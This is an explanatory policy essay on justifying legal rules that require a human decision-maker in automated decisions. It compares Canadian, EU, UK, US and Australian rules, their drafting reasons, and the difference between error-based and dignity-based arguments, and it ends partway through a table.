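# Justifying Rules That Require a Human Decision-Maker

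## What the rules require and what has to be justified

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a person must make, confirm or be available to review a decision that a machine could make. Governments write such rules for decisions that seriously affect an individual, such as whether a family receives a welfare payment or an applicant gets a job. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the idea, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed it. A binding rule takes staff time and can slow decisions down, so whoever drafts one has to explain the value of the person's involvement. That explanation depends on what the rule requires the person to do.

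Software might score the records of a household that receives a subsidy for its energy bills, classify the household as no longer eligible, and stop the subsidy. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in their August draft, include a cut of this kind as an example and require the organisation to tell the household when the cut takes effect and give specific reasons for it. A rule that also requires a human could take different forms. It could require a caseworker to decide before any payment stops. It could let the software decide and have a caseworker open the file only if the household complains, perhaps after a month without the money. Or it could put a supervisor in charge of the software as a whole, who might never see this household's file.

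### Five forms of requirement

The forms below are ordered from strictest to loosest by how much of the decision a person must make. The order does not reflect how well they work.

The strictest rules reserve the decision to a person. Canada's federal government does this for some of its own decisions, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II the software may decide alone, while at levels III and IV a human makes the final decision. Software may still advise that human. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends the directive's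 other duties to partial automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision. Some proposals go further and keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. Canada's directive does not, and the energy-subsidy household would get a human decision only if the questionnaire put the system at level III or above.

A slightly looser rule bans solely automated decisions, which a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits such decisions where they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public benefits, because a legislature can use it to let an agency automate decisions. The ban also leaves room for mixed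 decisions, in which a machine recommends or screens and a person confirms, changes or reviews the result.

From 1 January 2027, California's regulations on automated decisions require a business to let people opt out of the technology for significant decisions such as lending, housing and hiring. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the business may instead meet a looser requirement by offering an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. The regulations also exempt some hiring and admission tools. They bind only private businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use and do not list public benefits, so they would not cover a household whose subsidy comes from a state agency.

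Under a right of appeal to a person, the software decides and a human comes in afterwards. The UK moved to this form in 2026. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British copy of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, under which an organisation that takes a significant decision by machine alone must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
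- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive scheme. The new scheme has applied since 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions. Part of the old ban survives for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. A machine may not make these decisions alone unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrower legal condition holds. Many disability benefits depend on health records, so a British benefits agency may have to apply the stricter rule to one payment and the looser rule to the next.

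Colorado has also chosen an appeal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill covers public benefits, including renewals. However, it places its duties on a "deployer", defined as a person doing business in Colorado, and that definition does not clearly include a state agency running its own software. Anyone borrowing the text for a rule about public bodies should state expressly that it covers them.

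The loosest form is a duty to oversee. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them in use, and override or stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. For those systems, Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case, or even look at it.

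### When a decision counts as human

Most of these forms depend on a legal line between a person's decision and a machine's. The line is easiest to draw when no person took part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and worked with the Dutch on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) sets out the finding. Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and as significant because a blocked driver cannot earn.

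According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, which carries a Reuters report, Uber plans to appeal the fine, maintains that it never automated permanent removals, and says it removed 126 drivers over ratings in 2021. Even if the fine stands, it gives a drafter little guidance on the harder case, in which a person looked at the screen and approved what was on it.

The UK has a statutory test for that case. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The minister can also settle particular cases by regulation. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the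 British privacy regulator, builds on the same phrase. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the guidance, reports evidence that organisations apply the phrase inconsistently.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have stepped in but never did. Under the general test, which concerns involvement in the decision itself, that opportunity would probably not be enough. If a drafter writes only "subject to human review", it is unclear which test is meant.

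American texts specify in more detail what counts as human involvement. California's regulations, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises them, count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's bill defines "meaningful human review" similarly. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors.

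Together with the time requirement in Colorado's rules (below), these texts support a working definition of meaningful involvement as review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. The definition sets conditions for reviewers, but the evidence is mixed on whether those who meet them catch errors.

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under the bill on 19 November 2026 that shift the burden of proof. The bill applies only where software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer could therefore argue that the bill does not apply because a recruiter, not the score, made the choice. The August draft offered two standards for handling that argument. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), they differed mainly in how hard it would be for an organisation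 to rebut a presumption of influence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment specialist's account, quotes the adopted version, which presumes that software influenced the result if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed that output before or during the decision.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that separate review, while a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot. Relevant evidence includes the decision-maker's available time, expertise and authority, and whether the organisation has made decisions that went against the software. Oddly, this last factor could count against a reviewer who almost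 always agrees with the software because it is very accurate.

In the UK, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Colorado presumes that its rules apply if a human reviewer saw the score, unless the organisation can prove that the reviewer's own analysis decided the outcome. The presumption determines who receives a notice and a right to ask for review, but it does not forbid the software.

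The notice can take up to 30 days from the decision. According to Staney, an organisation then has 45 days to complete a review after someone asks for one, and AI may not assist the reviewer. If both periods run in full, a person who asks for review on the day the notice arrives gets an answer about 75 days after the decision. That wait may be tolerable for a rejected job applicant, but it is a long time to go without help with heating bills, unless the payment continues in the meantime.

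As of early December 2026, Colorado's rules are adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Errors, reasons and the baseline

Errors in eligibility decisions are either wrongful denials, which refuse people who qualify, or wrongful grants, which approve people who don't. Wrongful denials also include ending a subsidy that should have continued and, for most purposes, demanding repayment of a debt the claimant never owed. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised such debts automatically, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites the royal commission into the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, even though wrongful denials mainly harm households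 and wrongful grants mainly harm taxpayers.

Reasons for requiring a human decision also come in two kinds. Instrumental reasons are based on better results, such as fewer wrongful denials. Dignity reasons are based on how the process treats the person, whatever the result. For example, someone might be owed a hearing from another human being even if the hearing changes nothing. If the software turns out to make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, an instrumental reason based on accuracy starts to count against the rule. A dignity reason still applies, but its defender now has to argue that the treatment is worth the additional mistakes. Lawmakers often give both kinds of reason in one sentence, which makes it hard to tell what would change their minds.

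An impact assessment is the official document that sets out a proposed rule's expected costs, benefits and other effects. The ICO's draft impact assessment, for example, includes what organisations will spend on becoming familiar with the new guidance. (Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, despite its name, rates a particular system under a rule that already exists.) Not every rule gets an impact assessment. In Colorado, anyone may request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Even so, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained in October that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what compliance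 would cost. The Chamber represents businesses that want more time and a narrower rule, but the complaint is fair, because without figures neither side can show whether the rule is worth its cost.

An impact assessment measures a rule's effects against a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. The rule's effect on errors is the number made with the rule in force minus the number made in the baseline. Most problems with this kind of justification arise because one of those two figures is imaginary.

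For example, suppose software reviews 10,000 energy subsidies a year and ends 1,000 of them, 200 wrongly. It also continues 300 that it should have ended. A proposed rule would require a caseworker to confirm every termination. Caseworkers working at a normal pace restore 60 of the 200 wrongly ended subsidies, but also 30 of the 800 that the software was right to end.

| What the analyst assumes | Change in wrongful denials | Change in wrongful grants |
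|---|---|---|
| Real software, real caseworkers | 60 fewer | 30 more |
| Real software, ideal caseworkers who catch every wrongful termination | 200 fewer | none |
| Ideal software that never errs, real caseworkers | none | about 41 more |
| Caseworkers already check informally, restoring 40 wrongly and 20 rightly ended subsidies | 20 fewer | 10 more |

Assuming an ideal caseworker makes the rule look more than three times as good at preventing wrongful denials as it is. Assuming an ideal machine makes the rule look purely harmful, because the machine would end 1,100 subsidies, all rightly, and caseworkers who restore 30 in every 800 of those would wrongly restore about 41. The bottom row involves no idealisation, and analysts can easily overlook it. If the agency's staff already review terminations without being legally required to, analysts can credit the rule only with what it adds to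 that practice.

When the proposal is to remove a requirement, as the UK largely did in 2025, the baseline is the human process that the old rule produced, including its backlogs and tired reviewers. Supporters of the old rule will be tempted to assume those reviewers are at their best, and supporters of the change will be tempted to accept the vendor's description of the software.

### Why each form needs its own justification

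The five forms put a person at different points in the process, so evidence for one often doesn't support another. The energy-subsidy case shows what someone defending each form would have to prove.

| Form | What happens to the household | What the justification has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reserved to a person | A caseworker decides before any payment stops | That a caseworker's judgment is worth its cost in every case, including the many easy ones |
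| Ban on solely automated decisions | A caseworker examines the software's result and can change it | That the examination will be real, and will not shrink to a click |
| Right to opt out | A caseworker decides, if the household asked in advance | That households can tell which route suits them, and that the manual route is not much slower or less accurate |
| Right of appeal to a person | The payment may stop first; a caseworker looks again on request | That wrongly refused households do appeal, and can bear the wait |
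| Duty to oversee | Usually nothing changes in the single case | That supervisors can spot a fault in the pattern of results and act on it in time |

A right of appeal rarely corrects wrongful grants, because people who receive money they are not due have no reason to contest the decision. A drafter who worries about overpayment needs another form of rule or another remedy. Success rates on appeal are also weak evidence for reserving all decisions to people. They cover only households that had the time and confidence to appeal, and errors could be more or less common among those that did not.

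A dignity-based reason for one rule doesn't automatically support another either. If people deserve to put their case to someone who can respond, an appeal may be enough, but that reason doesn't support requiring a caseworker to sign a file that the household never discusses with anyone. A duty to oversee gives the household nobody to talk to, so it has to be justified almost wholly on instrumental grounds.

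Forms also overlap, which changes what a stricter rule should be compared with. Where the law already grants an appeal, the alternative to making a caseworker decide first is a software decision that can be appealed. The case for the stricter rule then rests on the harm appeals don't prevent, since some households never appeal and those that do go weeks without payment.

For someone writing a justification, or judging one, the work runs in this order:

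1. Name the form of requirement and write down what would count as meaningful involvement.
2. Find the reasons that lawmakers or officials have given, and separate the instrumental ones from the dignity ones.
3. State the dignity reason precisely enough that someone could disagree with it.
4. Fix the baseline, then estimate both kinds of error with and without the rule.
5. Work out who bears those errors, and what they do to health and safety.
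6. Weigh the results against dignity, by cost-benefit analysis and by the legal and moral tests that apply.

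## Finding the reasons lawmakers have given

Once a drafter has named the form of requirement, the next job is to find out why lawmakers wanted a person involved. The operative text of a rule rarely explains this. The reasons are usually in the papers around it, and some of those papers deserve more trust than others:

- Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Legislators negotiate them together with the articles, so they come closest to an agreed statement of reasons. Courts use them to interpret an article, but a recital imposes no duty by itself.
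- Governments and the European Commission publish explanatory memoranda, or statements of reasons, with their proposals. These explain the version proposed, which may differ a good deal from the version that passed.
- Committee reports and ministers' speeches show what legislators thought they were doing. Speakers want votes, and they tend to give any reason that might win one.
- Impact assessments are the likeliest place to find figures, as with California's privacy regulations. Many cover a whole bill, though, and have little on the clause about human decisions.

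For each reason, it helps to record the exact words, the draft of the rule they accompanied, and any evidence the author cited. It also helps to ask what finding would make the author withdraw the reason. If the author would withdraw it because software had improved, the reason is instrumental.

### France and the first European drafts

Rules of this kind go back to France's 1978 data protection law, which grew out of a scandal about databases. A press report had revealed SAFARI, a government project to link all public files on each citizen through a single identifier. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), the report of the official commission that followed, describes the strong reaction from the press and public in 1974. Automated decisions were a secondary matter. Djeffal (2020) traces the drafting in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* and notes that legislators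 feared the database as a present danger and automated decisions as a future one.

The government's 1976 bill would have stopped courts and public bodies from judging a person's conduct solely by automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts, so that a judge could not rely on an automated personality profile even in part. But the final text was narrower than the bill in covering only processing that defined someone's profile or personality. It would probably not have covered a formula that checks a household's income against a limit.

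A 1977 report by Senator Jacques Thyraud for the Senate's law committee gives the reasons. As Djeffal quotes it, legislators feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they admitted that human decisions might be "fallible". They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone had to interpret the law. They had in mind the "crime coefficients" then under discussion in the United States.

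The admission that people are fallible makes this record unusually clear. Someone who concedes that officials make mistakes but still wants them to decide is relying at least partly on a dignity reason. Article 1 of the bill, in the French Senate's text, also suggests such a reason. It requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm "human identity", human rights, privacy or liberties. The legislators offered no evidence for any of this, and could hardly have done so, because the systems they feared did not yet exist in France.

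France relaxed the rule for public bodies in 2018 but kept the bar on courts. An agency may now decide an individual case by algorithm alone if it meets certain conditions, including being able to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm worked.

The European Commission took up the French idea in its first proposal for a data protection directive, issued with its *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). The draft gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. According to the Commission, profiling by powerful institutions "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes" when the institution decides from the person's "data shadow" alone. Wanting people to have a say is a reason based on dignity, because it would apply even if every profile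 were accurate, although a person's say can also correct mistakes.

Two years later the European Commission added a different worry. In the memorandum to its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), it warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and so abdicate responsibility. The Commission said this might become a major problem in future, so this too was a forecast without evidence.

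The 1992 reason also fits its rule badly. The Commission was worried about an official who receives a machine's result and defers to it, but the draft article covered only decisions based solely on automatic processing. A caseworker who approves every energy-subsidy termination that appears on the screen is doing what the Commission feared, yet on a literal reading the ban does not apply, because a person took part. A drafter can cite the 1992 memorandum in support of a test of meaningful involvement, but it gives much weaker support to a bare ban on solely automated decisions.

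In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A case therefore no longer falls outside the rule merely because an employee of the lender is involved.

The exceptions in successive drafts can also suggest lawmakers' reasons. The European Parliament wanted to let people consent to automated decisions, but the Commission ruled consent out, and Article 15 of the directive adopted in 1995 had no such exception. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, allows automated decisions with explicit consent. Lawmakers who allowed consent probably saw the protection as the individual's to give up, while those who ruled it out may have thought the treatment wrong in itself, or doubted that people facing a powerful institution consent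 freely. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the role of dignity in this European history.

### From the GDPR to the AI Act

During negotiations on the GDPR, Parliament tried to address officials who defer to automated output. Its 2014 text covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment, with an explanation of the decision. The word "predominantly" was dropped in talks with the Commission and the member states. Parliament's reasons for wanting a wider rule are therefore poor evidence of why the EU adopted the narrower one.

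Recital 71, which accompanies the final Article 22, gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruiting "without any human intervention". It then lists safeguards, including information, human intervention, a chance to express a view, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

Only the second half of recital 71 deals with error and bias, and its remedies are mostly technical. Organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccurate data, reduce the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects. The legislators did not explain there what human intervention adds to these measures. A drafter who cites the recital as proof that the EU requires a person because people catch errors is inferring a link that the text does not state.

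The Commission also had a commercial reason. According to Djeffal, it did not want to hamper useful services, and it feared that people would use existing services less if they expected constant monitoring. Public trust mattered here as a way to grow the market.

Djeffal reads Article 22 more broadly, as a duty to design systems to protect all of a person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Human involvement is then one safeguard among several. A tax authority that explained its fraud-detection system to each taxpayer might help cheats avoid it, so independent oversight could protect people better than individual explanations. The article's general reference to safeguards gives this reading some support. But the reading makes Article 22 less useful as a reason to require a person in particular.

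Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", especially risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the Commission's proposal had called oversight and other measures "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks". Most of this reasoning is instrumental, but the reference to "fundamental rights" also brings in a dignity reason, because the EU's list of those rights begins with human dignity.

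The recital on public benefits is more specific. It states that people who apply for essential benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in their dealings with the authority, and that a bad system could infringe their rights to social protection, non-discrimination, dignity or an effective remedy. This is a good reason to treat a benefits system as high-risk, but it doesn't establish whether a supervisor would notice the infringement.

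Article 14 also deals with the Commission's worry from 1992 that people will rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency now called "automation bias". Providers must design systems so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency. The Article does not address the empirical question of whether awareness reduces it.

The AI Act became law in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check when it starts to apply to the system in question.

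### The United States

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The last of its five principles is that people "should be able to opt out, where appropriate," and have access to a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems. Unusually, the blueprint supports each principle with examples of things that had gone wrong.

A fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people, who had wages withheld and tax refunds seized without any chance to explain themselves to a person. Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone, and many without one could not get benefits. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she was refused pain relief.

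These cases are evidence, but they include only failures by machines. Without similar information on officials' mistakes, they cannot show that a person would do better. The hospital case even suggests otherwise, because doctors were present but afraid to override the software. It supports giving staff the authority and confidence to disagree, which requiring their presence would not do.

The blueprint was never binding and is now in the archive of the Biden White House. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum with binding instructions for federal agencies. Agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to provide human oversight and a route to human review. They also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where feasible. An agency could waive the opt-out if it showed that the human alternative would be less fair, or that offering it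 would cause undue hardship.

That waiver is better evidence of the reason for the opt-out than most preambles are. If an agency may remove the human route once it proves less fair, the drafters valued that route mainly for its results. If their reason had been dignity, a finding that the human route was less fair would not justify removing it, though hardship still might.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new version's stated aims are faster adoption of AI, good governance and public trust. It keeps human oversight and timely human review for "high-impact" uses, with qualifications such as "when appropriate", but drops the general opt-out. Two administrations with quite different views on AI both included a right of appeal to a person, which suggests that this form of human involvement depends least on ideology.

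### Governments that loosened or reconsidered their rules

A drafter should read the case for loosening a rule as closely as the case for adopting it, because it often contains the best objections to the rule. The British reform began with a 2021 report to the prime minister by three Conservative MPs, who recommended abolishing Article 22. They argued that automating routine work was costly because organisations had to maintain a separate manual process for people who objected to automation. Their stronger objection was that Article 22 does not cover decisions a human has reviewed, even though these can still be wrong, biased or impossible to explain.

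The second argument is a good one and resembles the Commission's worry in 1992, but it does not clearly justify abolishing Article 22. Someone who accepts it could equally extend the safeguards to mixed decisions, as Colorado has partly done. Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed removing the article, and ministers chose to rewrite it instead, which led to the 2025 Act.

Opponents of the change raised concerns about bias and power. In Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, a critic who had proposed amendments with colleagues defended the old protections as a safeguard against biased decisions and "unfair power imbalances". One of the critic's examples was the delivery company Deliveroo. The Italian data protection authority found that the company's automated management of more than 8,000 riders was unlawful. That ruling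 is evidence that Deliveroo broke the law, but it doesn't show that human managers would have treated the riders more fairly, which an argument from bias needs to show.

Parts of the new British rules are still unsettled. Burges Salmon (2026), a law firm, reports that regulations effective from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the firm expected later in the year. Ministers can also vary or expand the required safeguards by regulation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. A justification that treats the current four safeguards as fixed could therefore go out of date even if Parliament passes no new Act.

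The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, which would reduce the burden on organisations of not knowing what the law permits. That is a fair consideration, but it has no bearing on whether a person improves the decision. In 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells still described Article 22 as a default prohibition and did not expect the omnibus to bring EU law into line with the UK's more permissive approach.

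Australia has moved the other way, at least in debate, because of Robodebt. The scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The claimant had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but appeared to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights and had to disprove the debt. In July 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful.

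Robodebt is the strongest evidence in this record that automation can do great harm, but it supports requiring meaningful human involvement, and legal checks on a system before launch, much better than it supports requiring a human signature on each debt. Ministers and officials chose the averaging method, and a caseworker told to apply it would have raised the same false debts, only more slowly. Caseworkers would have caught many of the errors if they had had the time to ask for payslips and the authority to reject an average.

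The royal commission's recommendations fit that reading. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language information for the public, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 asked it to consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and neither recommendation called for a human to make each decision.

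On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill to implement both recommendations. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, the bill would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgments and would require that humans can override high-risk systems. These provisions go further than the royal commission did, so lawmakers need to give separate reasons for them.

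Kate Chaney's best reason comes from aged care. For most of a year, an automated tool decided support packages for older Australians, and staff could not override it. In her second reading speech, quoted in *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026), Chaney said that people with decades of experience thought some results were clearly wrong, and that older people were losing support as their condition declined. In the statement that accompanied the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), she added that an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate had forced a partial fix. The fix applies only to "clearly incorrect" cases.

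This is better evidence for an override than Robodebt is, because trained staff apparently saw the errors and had no power to correct them. It is still incomplete, because one cannot tell from complaints how often staff would have overridden a correct result. Chaney also conceded that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, and can free public servants for complex cases that need judgment and empathy.

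The other main reason is trust. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, presents the framework as a way to get decisions right and build community trust. According to the statement on the bill, more than 80 per cent of the people Chaney surveyed were uncomfortable with government automating decisions about them, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules. More than 760 constituents took part in the consultation. A survey by an MP campaigning for a bill probably attracts people who already care about the subject, so the figures show that concern exists but are a poor measure of how common it is.

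The bill was before parliament in September, with no votes recorded. Wright wrote that month that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. This slightly overstates the case, because iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading a federal move to regulate. In July, Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, had already listed a framework for automated decisions among the government's AI safety priorities. Three years after the royal commission, Australia still has only a plan for such a law.

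### Sorting the reasons

Protecting jobs is not among the European, British, Australian and federal American reasons above, though drafters often suspect it is a motive. In New York, however, the LOADinG Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, combined human review of state agencies' automated decisions with protection for public employees whom automation might displace. Job protection is a legitimate aim, but it benefits staff, and a drafter should not count it as a benefit to claimants.

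| Reason | Where lawmakers gave it | Evidence they offered |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity, including having a say | French Senate report, 1977; European Commission, 1990; AI Act, within "fundamental rights" | None; asserted |
| Error | US blueprint; AI Act, as risks to health and safety; Australian bill | Individual cases in the US; a royal commission and complaints in Australia; no comparison with human error rates |
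| Bias | GDPR recital 71, mainly as a matter for better statistics; US memorandum of 2024; British critics of the 2025 Act | A regulator's ruling, from the British critics; otherwise asserted |
| Accountability | French Senate report, 1977; European Commission, 1992 | None; both were forecasts |
| Public trust | European Commission on the GDPR; US memorandum of 2025; Australian bill | One survey, by the bill's sponsor |
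| Protection of jobs | New York's act of 2024 | None in the act's text |

Accountability is the hardest of these reasons to classify. It is instrumental if lawmakers want it because officials take more care over decisions they must answer for, which evidence could refute. It is a dignity reason if they believe a person is owed someone who will answer for what was done to them. The French senators and the Commission could have meant either.

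The lack of evidence extends beyond the texts in the table. Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial American risk-assessment tools. Policymakers invoked human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight advances them. When they cited research on how people work with algorithms, they usually did so to express reservations, mainly that people rely too much on a machine's advice. The documents are not a random sample, and the survey predates the final AI Act, but Article 14 of the Act fits the pattern because it both requires oversight and warns about automation bias.

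The legal scholar Yuval Shany has studied these justifications for another purpose, to judge whether a right to a human decision is becoming an international human right. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) compares the reasons lawmakers and campaigners give for this right with the reasons given for earlier new rights. The earlier justifications consisted of moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and a showing of broad political support. Shany describes the method as mostly descriptive. It tests whether a justification resembles those that succeeded in the past, not whether the justification is sound.

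Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* summarizes the study, which takes the moral claims from preambles, explanatory reports and drafting records. Lawmakers objected that automated decisions can be arbitrary and open to abuse of power, that they lack accountability and democratic legitimacy, and that the people concerned cannot take part. They also feared discrimination, and thought that a process without empathy, which replaces people with their "data shadows" (a phrase from 1990), was incompatible with dignity.

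Lawmakers' analysis of the problem is less thorough. Shany expects this element to include a cost-benefit analysis that favours the new right. Lawmakers mostly observed that AI is changing fast, reaching into more of life and having uncertain effects. They were particularly concerned about facial recognition by police and prediction in the courts. Uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't replace an estimate of what a rule would achieve.

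Lawmakers also tended not to claim broad political support, although Shany thinks they increasingly could. An African Union convention containing the right took effect in June 2023. A revised Council of Europe convention with a similar right needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and 31 states had ratified it by December 2023. Shany concludes that the right is well on its way to recognition. A drafter can cite this work to show that a human-decision requirement is a familiar kind of rule with respectable supporters, but not to show that the rule is effective, because governments that copy each other's laws also copy the untested assumptions behind them.

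### Two common faults

One mistake is to run several reasons together, as in "Human review protects dignity, prevents errors and maintains public confidence." Giving each claim its own sentence, followed by the finding that would disprove it, fixes this. The claim about errors might be disproved by a trial in which reviewers restored no more wrongly ended subsidies than the agency's existing checks do. A survey might disprove the claim about public confidence if claimants trusted the process no more after human review was introduced.

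The other fault is to assert a dignity reason and then support it with evidence of error. A drafter might write that judging people from their data alone degrades them, and cite Robodebt. But Robodebt's debts were false, and a correct formula would not have produced them. If the dignity reason is sound, it should also apply to a claimant whose debt is real and whom no one has heard.

Evidence about how people experience the process is more relevant. Green cites studies in which people regarded decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by algorithms. These studies are evidence of how people feel. Showing that the feelings reflect a wrong takes a further argument, because people can resent fair treatment and fail to notice degrading treatment.

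For the energy subsidy in the earlier example, a drafter who avoided both faults might write: "We expect caseworkers to restore about 60 wrongly ended subsidies a year, and to restore about 30 others by mistake. We would require a caseworker to hear the household first even if the error rates were equal, because a household that may lose its heating support is owed a hearing." A critic could challenge the first sentence with data but would need a different kind of argument against the second. The drafter still has to explain why a hearing is owed and why a machine could not provide it.

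## Stating the dignity reason precisely

A drafter who wants to require a hearing before any energy subsidy ends cannot defend the requirement by appealing to "dignity" alone, because people use the word for several different claims. *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq's 2020 critique of rules that require a human decision-maker, cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices.

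If the drafter doesn't choose a meaning for dignity, someone else will. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examine the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They point out that assessing a risk to dignity requires first choosing a conception of dignity, and that the proposal spread such choices among several actors. Most makers of high-risk systems would have assessed their own compliance. A vendor deciding what dignity requires of its own product will probably choose a requirement it can easily meet.

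### Five claims and three questions

The table separates five claims about dignity and applies three questions to each. If a claim implies that a perfectly accurate machine would not wrong the person, it is an instrumental reason. If the claim covers approvals as well as refusals, a rule that sends only refusals to a person is too narrow. If a machine process with a hearing and reasons could satisfy the claim, the claim supports a better procedure but not a requirement that a human decide.

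| What the person is due | Would a perfectly accurate machine still wrong the person? | Does the claim cover approvals? | Could a machine process with a hearing and reasons satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be handled as an object or a number | Yes | Yes, unless its defender narrows it | No, if only a human can show respect |
| To be heard | Yes, if a hearing matters apart from its result | Rarely | Perhaps |
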